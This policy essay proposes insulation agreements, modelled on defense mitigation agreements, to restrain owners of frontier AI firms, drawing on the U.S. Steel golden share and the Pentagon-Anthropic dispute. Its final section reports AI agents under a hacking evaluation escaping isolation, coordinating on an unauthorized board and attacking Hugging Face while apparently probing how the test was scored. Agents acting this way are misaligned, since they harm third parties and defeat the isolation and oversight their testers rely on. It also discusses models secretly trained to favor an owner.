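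While Donald Trump is president, the charter requires the consent of Trump or someone he designates. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House said the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the charter names only Trump. A later president could still try to influence the two departments, but would not have Trump's personal veto.

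In November 2025, Trump gave his consent powers to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, to U.S. Steel's board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). The company had described this seat as being for an "independent director". Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel but not of the administration, since his appointment lasts only while he works for the government. Some of the terms in the table may have changed, because the letter cites a sixth version of the charter, and the version filed in June was the fifth, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*.

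### What the government has done with its vetoes

Trump claimed in 2025 that he had vetoed a plan to close the Granite City plant. David Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive, denied this in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the company had restarted a furnace there because demand had risen, though he accepted that closing a plant would require approval. Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* reports that he said in April 2026 that the government's golden share had not changed the company's strategy.

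Lutnick gave a different impression two months later. When a reporter asked whether the government had used the share, directly or indirectly, he answered "A little bit", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He summed up the policy as "noses in, fingers out" and described conversations in which officials encouraged the company to grow instead of making cuts. He also said Burritt could call him or the president when a problem came up.

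Both accounts may be accurate, since a company that learns by phone that officials dislike a plan may never submit it for approval. Neither man is neutral, because Burritt needs the administration's goodwill and Lutnick has a political reason to take credit for protecting steelworkers. A list of formal vetoes would not settle the question either, because it would omit plans the company dropped after a call.

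The golden share has also complicated U.S. Steel's contract talks with the United Steelworkers union, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Noah (2026) argues in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that because the share lets Trump stop the company from cutting pay or closing plants, he will find it difficult to tell workers that he has no role in their dispute with management.

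### When the government can veto business decisions

Nippon Steel's agreement is nearly the reverse of a proxy agreement, since Nippon can take part in ordinary management but needs consent to close a plant. Such a veto is much easier to enforce than TikTok's draft agreement would have been. Workers would notice if their plant closed, and officials can compare the company's prices with the index. Enforcement doesn't require reading millions of lines of code or interpreting what a manager meant on a call. But a veto can't make Nippon run a plant well, because it can only block the company's actions.

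Some of the vetoes have only a weak connection to national security. For example, if the steel index averaged $900 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel would need the government's consent to sell at an average below $765. This protects rival steelmakers from being undercut but raises prices for the company's customers, possibly including defense manufacturers. Trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted in Techdirt, argues that the military needs very little American steel and gets none of it from U.S. Steel. The government could reply that it might need far more in a long war, but that is a better argument for keeping the mills open than for setting a minimum price.

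The clause sets no criteria for the president's consent and does not require him to give reasons. He could refuse to let U.S. Steel buy a competitor because the purchase threatened the supply of steel, or because the company had declined to build a plant in a politically important state. The union's president, David McCall, called the share "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation", according to American Machinist's *Nippon Steel Completes US Steel Takeover*.

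Using the same kind of share to control TikTok's recommendations would also raise a constitutional problem. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok, it noted that the First Amendment bars the American government from controlling a social media company the way China might control TikTok. Washington therefore could not simply take over ByteDance's power to decide which videos Americans see.

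## What an insulation agreement for a frontier AI firm would contain

The owner of a frontier AI firm could cause harm most directly by taking a model's weights (the numbers set in training) and running a private copy that the firm can't monitor. The owner could also overrule the firm's safety decisions and release a model that the firm's staff think is dangerous. Or the owner could get secret or exclusive use of a model, for example by keeping the best hacking model for itself or having engineers train a public model to favor the owner's interests.

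An American owner could do all of this as easily as a foreign one, so an insulation agreement for an AI firm would have to cover both.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply FOCI agreements to AI firms, so the design here is based on the defense model. The nearest proposal is from two law professors, Fan and Nguyen, who want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. *Soft Nationalization*, a forum post, predicts that the US government will gain control of AI firms gradually, through many separate policies, rather than by taking them over. An insulation agreement could be one of those policies.

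### When boards are the right tool

Verstein thinks the government should use mitigation agreements less often but make them available for more kinds of company. He wants fewer because they are expensive and may give officials an excuse to keep a contractor they should drop. They also don't protect against hackers, who he says cause a growing share of leaks. A proxy board would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing an AI firm's weights over the internet. So an agreement is worth its cost only if the owner is a large part of the danger.

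He argues for wider availability because the incentives that make some foreign owners dangerous also exist at American companies. Boeing, which the FOCI rules do not cover, earned about 58 percent of its 2014 revenue outside the United States, so foreign customers may have more influence over it than a few Canadian shareholders have over a small contractor in Maryland.

Verstein also suggests similar boards for large banks, whose shareholders can profit from risks that mostly fall on the public. Similarly, an AI firm's owner who releases a dangerous model early collects the revenue, while other people suffer most of the harm.

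Verstein thinks his argument about training people to take over companies in wartime applies to other emergencies. After the 2008 financial crisis, bailed-out firms paid large bonuses to keep employees who may have helped cause the crisis, because few others understood the firms' positions. An AI firm might be just as hard for outsiders to run.

DCSA prefers a few standard templates because they are easier to monitor, but Verstein favors agreements written for each company. Individual agreements would be practical for frontier AI firms because there are few of them.

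### Who controls xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI

Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Before SpaceX's public offering, he had about 85 percent of the votes, as Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reported, and it was nearly impossible to dismiss him without his support. Shareholders must together hold 3 percent of the stock to sue, which is $45 billion worth of shares at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Musk has more control of SpaceX than he once said he wanted at Tesla, which was enough to guide the company while still letting shareholders remove him if he went "crazy".

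Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the company's October 2026 filing sets out five classes of shares and offers only one to the public. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

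Each founder will also have ordinary shares carrying about 1.6 percent of the votes, according to Financial Express. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61 percent of the votes while owning about 22 percent of the ordinary shares. No founder has control alone, because each gets one vote on how to use the special share.

An expert told Fortune (2026) that an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general gives OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, vetoes over safety and security. The current size of the Foundation's stake is unconfirmed.

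The newsletter Aroko reports that MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in TikTok's American business, holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The size of these stakes is unconfirmed, as is whether they include any rights over the board.

Suppliers, like shareholders, can influence a firm. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years for computing capacity, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. That makes a rival's controlling owner one of Anthropic's suppliers. The contract's $45 billion total is about 6 percent of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Mowshowitz (2026) attributes to Anthropic in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic could probably survive losing the contract, but a smaller firm with one supplier might have to do what the supplier wanted.

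### What would trigger an agreement

A defense contractor needs an agreement when it wants classified work and a foreign interest has power over it. By analogy, an AI firm would need one when it has a sufficiently dangerous model and an owner with enough power to misuse that model.

The government already has a rough category for the first condition. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a federal framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Fortune's source indicated that neither the capabilities nor the risks had a settled definition. An insulation agreement would need a clearer test, such as a model's score on an official evaluation of its hacking ability, because a firm must know when its owner is about to lose some control.

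The second condition could follow the CFIUS definition of control but drop the requirement that the owner be foreign. Under that definition, as Compute Law Blog explains, a minority investor can have control if it has board seats and vetoes over the budget or senior appointments. The test should also cover loans and supply contracts, as the foreign-interest certificate does for defense firms. Otherwise an owner could give up its votes and still control the firm through its computing contract.

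### Approved directors and the safety committee

Under the defense model, the owner nominates directors and DCSA approves them. An AI firm's founder might know every qualified candidate personally, so it would be better for an independent panel to make the nominations. Anyone with past ties to the owner would be ineligible, and at least one director should be able to tell whether a safety test supports the staff's conclusion.

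Insulated directors can also overreach. A paper described by Governance Intelligence calls this "Ben & Jerry's risk" and warns that such directors can harm both investors and the mission. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the ice cream company's social mission. The board largely chose its own members, and the arrangement eventually broke down. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by listing the decisions its approved directors control and leaving the rest of the business to the ordinary board.

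Those decisions would belong to a safety committee, the equivalent of the government security committee. It would need to approve:

- the release of any model above the danger threshold;
- anyone's access to the weights, and any transfer of them;
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard;
- large internal uses of an unreleased model, including any use by the owner.

The last item matters because a power to block releases would not prevent exclusive use. An owner who wanted a model for itself would not want to release it.

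### Information barriers

The radar company can keep the British group's engineers off its network because they work for a different company. But an AI firm's controlling owner may be its chief executive, who works in the building and can promote the people who guard the weights. The agreement therefore has to restrict particular acts, even by insiders, as well as keep outsiders out. For example, the firm could require two approved employees to authorize any copy of the weights and send a record of it directly to the committee.

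Barriers based on nationality would be harder to operate. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. According to Just Security, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Keeping out one named owner and its affiliates should be much easier, although the owner could still use a friend's account.

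To prevent secret use, the agreement could let the owner use the firm's models only on the same terms as other customers. It could also require staff to report any instruction from the owner about how a model should behave. Like the radar company's engineers, the staff would have to recognize an improper request and be willing to report it.

### What the owner would keep

The owner would keep its profits and its right to sell its shares, as in defense. It could also keep a veto over mergers and bankruptcy.

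DCSA's standard proxy agreement would be dangerous for an AI firm unless it were changed, because it lets the owner ask the proxy holders to sell capital assets, and a model's weights are probably a capital asset. A founder could therefore lose every vote on safety and still require the firm to sell the weights to another company the founder owned. An AI agreement would have to exclude weights from this power and allow a sale of the whole firm only if the buyer accepted the same restrictions.

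### Inspection

The government already tests some models before release. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The tests are voluntary and measure what a model can do. They don't check whether an owner has copied the model or overruled the people who wanted to delay its release.

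*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them and of the firm's governance. An insulation agreement would depend mostly on the last two. Inspectors would check who had accessed the weights, who had approved each release and whether anyone had overridden a refusal. Gomez and colleagues judge governance audits to be the cheapest of the three and the slowest to go out of date.

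DCSA's yearly visits would be too infrequent for an AI firm. The paper puts major model releases at roughly 110 days apart, so about three could occur between inspections. Automatic logs and a standing inspector would work better. The firm could show its most sensitive material only in a controlled room, or for a limited time, to reduce the risk that inspectors leak secrets.

A public record would help outsiders too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI laboratories publish a map of their governance and a register of decisions. Under this proposal, the government could classify the contents of an entry about a military or intelligence program, but not the entry's existence. If mitigation agreements had worked this way, outsiders could at least have counted how often defense directors refused an owner's request.

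### A founder with 55 percent and a state fund with 12

Suppose an American founder is the chief executive of an AI firm and holds 55 percent of its votes. A foreign state fund holds 12 percent of both the shares and the votes. Scattered investors hold the rest.

If the firm wanted a facility clearance today, the FOCI rules would restrict the fund but not the founder. Under DCSA's guidance, a board resolution would probably be enough if the fund couldn't elect a director. If it could, a security control agreement (SCA) would probably be enough. A special security agreement (SSA) or proxy agreement would not normally apply, since the founder can outvote the fund by more than four to one.

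The two stricter instruments, the SSA and the proxy agreement, would have to treat the founder as an owner to restrain the founder as well as the fund. The table assumes that they do and that both use the safety committee described above. It also assumes that the fund may name one director and that the SCA covers only the fund, as it would now. The SSA board has the founder, two other senior managers, three outside directors and the fund's nominee.

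| Decision | SCA | SSA | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The founder, through management and the board | The safety committee, where outside directors have three of five votes | The proxy holders, through the board and committee |
| Access to the weights | Closed to the fund; the founder decides for everyone else | The safety committee, for both owners | The safety committee, for both owners |
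| Dismissing the chief executive | In practice, only the founder | The board; the outside directors need one more vote | The proxy holders |

The SCA would keep the fund away from secrets, as usual, but the founder could still copy the weights or order a release. As a cleared chief executive, the founder might also sit on the committee responsible for preventing this.

Under the SSA, the result depends on what counts as a safety decision. If the agreement treated a release as ordinary business, the full board would vote on it, and the founder could win four to three with the votes of the two managers and the fund's nominee. The managers might support the founder because the founder can end their careers.

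In a vote on the chief executive, if both managers stayed loyal to the founder, the three outside directors could dismiss the founder only with the support of the fund's nominee. A foreign government's fund with 12 percent of the shares would decide who ran an American AI firm. It could also trade its vote for favors from the founder. A better agreement would deny the fund a seat and bar the founder from voting on the founder's own job. The outside directors would then have three of the five remaining votes.

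A proxy agreement settles who controls the firm most clearly, because the proxy holders vote the founder's 55 percent and can replace the founder. It also has the biggest drawback, since the firm could lose the person who built it. The founder could stay as chief executive if the proxy holders agreed, but would work for them.

The 12 percent fund is the easier problem. US policy already favors foreign investments that give the investor no governance rights, managerial influence or non-public technical information, according to MoFo's *M&A Annual Review 2025*. The fund could accept those terms and still collect its profits. The founder has much more to lose and no obvious reason to sign.

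### How existing AI company arrangements compare

Anthropic's trust has some of the powers of proxy holders. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they choose most of the board. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they could replace directors who refused to do so.

The trust is less secure than a proxy agreement, however, because no government agency has to approve its trustees or any change to its powers. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust protects the company from outside investors better than from the founders. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an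 Anthropic manager, so the committee is closer to the independence DCSA requires of outside directors.

The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's 2025 commitments, and the Foundation's veto covers safety as well as secrets. But if this structure makes it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, the expert in Fortune would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the agreement. DCSA also renegotiates agreements, but it keeps its leverage because the contractor still needs a clearance. The attorneys general may have had the most leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed them to accept its restructuring.

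The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a controlling owner who ignored it would presumably face no legal penalty. None of these arrangements requires an owner to accept a government-approved board majority.

### Legal hooks

Procurement is the quickest route because the government can set conditions on what it buys. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would bar agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. The government could add a similar condition on who controls the seller. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that such rules reach only developers who want federal business, and that strict ones may drive developers away.

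SpaceX shows how strong that leverage might be. The government supplies a fifth of the company's revenue, according to Semafor, or roughly $3.7 billion of its 2025 total, which Musk would be reluctant to lose. But the government also depends on SpaceX's rockets, and the company has warned investors that it might prioritize its own data centers in space over new government work.

CFIUS could restrain the state fund but not an American founder. The committee has become more willing to consider unusual terms since the U.S. Steel deal. The law firm O'Melveny now suggests asking whether a foreign buyer would give the government governance or consent rights. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* predicts novel conditions in sensitive deals, but also reports that current policy aims for fewer and simpler mitigation agreements.

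Only a new statute could reliably bind a domestic owner who does not need government contracts. It would probably have to be federal, because Anthropic is a Delaware company while SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Texas as its state of incorporation, so a change to Delaware law would not cover xAI. Congress could possibly add such a rule to at least one draft bill, the Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as bipartisan.

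OpenAI's proposal would provide some of the inspection an insulation agreement needs, including yearly independent audits of large developers' internal controls and governance structures. But CAISI could only evaluate a model and recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release it, a power OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping. A controlling owner could therefore ignore CAISI's advice as long as the firm published CAISI's findings and its own response.

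A statute would also need a penalty that officials were willing to use. Mitch and colleagues describe a system that starts with a plan to correct the problem and escalates through penalties to suspending the firm's operations. For an insulation agreement, Congress could add a penalty for the owner, such as suspending its voting rights until it complied. That would punish an owner who broke the agreement without shutting down a model that millions of people use.

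## Where frontier AI development differs from classified defense work

Mitigation agreements work when a contractor wants classified government work, has a foreign owner at arm's length, and knows which of its files are sensitive. A frontier AI firm may lack all three. Anthropic already held a facility clearance when it clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026, and that dispute is the best available evidence on several of the differences.

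### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. DCSA gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

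That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

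On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

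Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon made the label official under two procurement laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

Hegseth's main argument was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the memorandum that justified the label. He warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two prohibitions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of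 Claude in a particular operation. Anthropic answered that it had no objection to that operation and could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

The two courts saw the same events differently:

| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
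| Danger from Claude | No greater than from any other AI model | Restrictions trained into Claude could make a defense system fail |

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces part of the opinion, in which the judges noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that the department acted only when the talks failed. Judge Rita Lin, in California, had looked at other parts of the record. These included Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, and an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, two days after the memorandum's date, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

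The rulings are easier to reconcile on the technical danger. Lin was right that Anthropic could not tamper with a model the Pentagon already had. But Anthropic would train the next one, and the majority thought the company might build the contractual limits into it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, though neither side showed how reliably those tests would find a hidden restriction.

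The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defense work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

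### A customer the firm can afford to lose

DCSA's leverage comes from the threat to take away classified work. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 8 percent of what the company has agreed to pay SpaceX for one month of computing. Anthropic lost the agreement over a single clause, so it is unlikely to hand its board to government-approved directors for the same money. Other firms may be more willing to bargain, since OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

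The government can also put pressure on a firm's other customers. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic offered evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no power to order defense contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*, the Justice Department conceded in the California case that contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. The government's lawful leverage was therefore much smaller than Hegseth's announcement implied.

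A statute would not depend on this leverage. Mitch and colleagues compared ways to make AI developers adopt security standards. They rated a statute above purchasing conditions for both security and likely compliance, but judged that it would burden industry the most. Their ratings are informed judgments drawn from other industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, and concern security practices rather than limits on owners.

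But a mitigation agreement is a bargain. The British group agreed to its terms because it wanted the radar company. If Congress took away a founder's votes by statute, the founder would not have agreed to anything and would probably go to court.

### An American founder who runs the company

American owners have constitutional rights that many foreign adversaries lack. Lin noted that one of the two supply chain laws omits the usual notice and hearing, presumably because Congress expected to use it mostly against foreigners. She held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. According to the passage quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of Claude that the company could have cleared up. The D.C. Circuit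 thought it was enough that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic of its decision and let the company contest it afterward.

A new law could satisfy either court by giving the founder reasons and a hearing before anyone else voted the founder's shares. A founder who expected to lose might copy the weights in the meantime, so Congress could let officials freeze their transfer during the hearing.

The law would also have to cover Americans explicitly. Anthropic complains in its petition that the D.C. Circuit "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had other threats in mind. The majority wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic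 does it". That approach would help with insulation because officials would not have to prove that a founder meant harm, but it can apply to an honest disagreement as easily as to sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

An AI firm's founder may also be its chief executive, a problem that no wording of the agreement can fully solve. When proxy holders shut out the British parent, the radar company's American managers carry on. An AI firm might have to keep its founder as a manager, much as the wartime government had to rehire Halbach. The person the agreement is supposed to restrain would then still direct the engineers who run the safeguards. Having those engineers report to the safety committee would help, although they would probably still care what the founder thought of them.

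### Work without marked boundaries

Classified documents carry markings and classified contracts have a defined scope, but a frontier AI firm's most important choices have no such boundaries. A decision about training data, or about how readily a model refuses requests, affects every customer at once.

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Lin's order contains no sign that Anthropic meant to obstruct the agency, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals came from a general safeguard that did not suit this customer. If approved directors had authority over "safety decisions", they would have to review most of the product or miss choices like the design of this safeguard.

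A mitigation agreement for an AI firm would work best if it covered only things with clear boundaries, such as model weights, which are files stored in known places, and releases, which happen on particular days. A firm can also build a separate model for one group of users, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security agencies. But such models presumably share researchers and training methods with the commercial ones, so guarding Claude Gov alone would not catch a flaw introduced earlier in development.

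Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because researchers carry them in their heads. A radar engineer who passes on a classified design commits a crime, while an AI researcher who takes a training method to the founder's other company may at most have broken a contract or trade secret law. Congress could make some methods secret by law, but that would restrict hiring and publication across much of the industry.

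### Misuse by people entitled to use the model

A mitigation agreement protects a defense contractor's radar code mainly by keeping it from the contractor's British parent company, which can't leak code it never sees. Restricting access would not be enough for an AI model. Even if the model never left the firm, an authorized employee could use it to attack a rival's network on the founder's orders. The agreement would have to control what people use the model for, as well as who can access it.

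Anthropic's two prohibitions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were only contractual, and the company could not see military users' prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one. The Pentagon could have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out. A safety committee would have just as little information about how a founder used a private copy of a model.

A better design would therefore ban private copies and send all internal use through a system whose logs the owner can't edit. Some misuse still wouldn't show up in the logs. If the founder described an attack on a rival as a security test, the logs would record it as one, and only someone who knew that the rival had never consented could tell the difference. Whistleblowers might supply that knowledge, and the statutory scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline protects them.

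These controls would do little about a model that the founder had secretly trained to favor the founder's interests. Inspectors would face the same difficulty as with TikTok's recommendations. At the May 2026 hearing in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She offered this as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust its supplier, but a safety committee would have the same trouble understanding its own firm's models, and only better testing could change that.

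### Influence without votes

An AI firm could file a version of the foreign-interest certificate that covered its computing suppliers and large customers, but that would only disclose its dependence on them. The dependence can be serious. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced any cloud company that sold to the military to stop renting computers to Anthropic. Anthropic could have lost much of its computing capacity without a shareholder vote. A statute could require suppliers to give a frontier AI firm several months' notice before cutting it off, and forbid them to demand changes to its models, but it could not create spare computing capacity for the firm to move to.

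Senior staff have a different kind of influence, because they can refuse an order or leave for a competitor, and they don't always take their employer's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows that in March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They did so even though OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon. DCSA tries to reduce outside influence on a contractor, but at an AI firm, staff who can refuse orders may be one of the better checks on a founder, and an agreement should probably protect them.

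### An approving agency that wants control

The Pentagon has little reason to abuse its powers under a proxy agreement at a radar company, because it mostly wants the radar to work and the designs to stay secret. But it might want to use an AI firm's model in ways that the directors are supposed to question.

If Anthropic had been under a proxy agreement in February 2026, Hegseth would not have needed a supply chain law to pressure the company. The Pentagon could have interpreted the proxy holders' duty to the national interest as a duty to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened to withdraw its approval of any holder who disagreed. The proxy holders might then have settled the dispute in a private vote, with no public refusal and nothing for a court to review.

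The Pentagon's supporters might accept that outcome because elected leaders, unlike a company's directors, answer to voters for how the military fights. After the D.C. ruling, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", MeriTalk reported. This is a strong argument against letting a supplier approve individual operations, but a much weaker one for letting the military choose the supplier's directors, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as Lin pointed out and Anthropic had offered. The directors would also oversee models that millions of civilians use. If the military chose them, an agreement meant to stop a founder from taking sole control of a powerful model could give that control to a president.

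Courts may be too slow to prevent this. Anthropic won a temporary order in California within a month of the Pentagon's notice, but it covered only one of the two laws involved. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. The final ruling came more than six months after the notice.

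Taking the power to approve directors away from any department that buys the models could reduce the danger. An independent commission could instead approve directors on grounds listed in the statute, publish its refusals and defend them in court. It should be able to block a release or a transfer of weights, but not order the firm to build a model or hand one over. Even then, it could hold up every release until the firm agreed to something unrelated, so the statute would have to forbid such conditions. A determined president could still pressure the commissioners.

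AI owners can also influence the government. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology, with Elon Musk as one of three co-leaders under Michael, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). If the Pentagon approved directors for AI firms, it would be judging Musk's xAI and its rivals while taking his advice. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, has said that participants gain no advantage in government purchasing. Three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy, and in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. The panel began months after the break with Anthropic, and there is no public sign that Musk was involved in that decision.

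### The attack on Hugging Face

These safeguards all assume that a person decides to misuse a model. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

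OpenAI's owners had nothing to gain from what the agents did, and there is no sign that any of them ordered it. A proxy board, a ban on foreign investors or a founder with no votes would not have changed the agents' behavior. There is also no equivalent of DCSA's vetting for agents, since DCSA examines a person's ties and record.

The safety committee in the proposed design would have to approve large internal uses of unreleased models, so it might have reviewed a test like this one. But a cautious committee would want hacking ability tested. To prevent the attack, the committee would have needed to ask for proof that the agents were isolated, and to have its own engineers who could check the proof.

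Independent directors at OpenAI would have depended on its managers to tell them that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For those four days, the directors would have had nothing to act on. They could have made it harder for the company to hide the incident afterward, and an agreement could require the company to report such incidents to the government immediately.

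Insulation might make an incident worse if an engineer needed two signatures or a committee vote to get into a system that had gone wrong. The agreement should therefore require approval to start a dangerous test but let any engineer on duty stop one.
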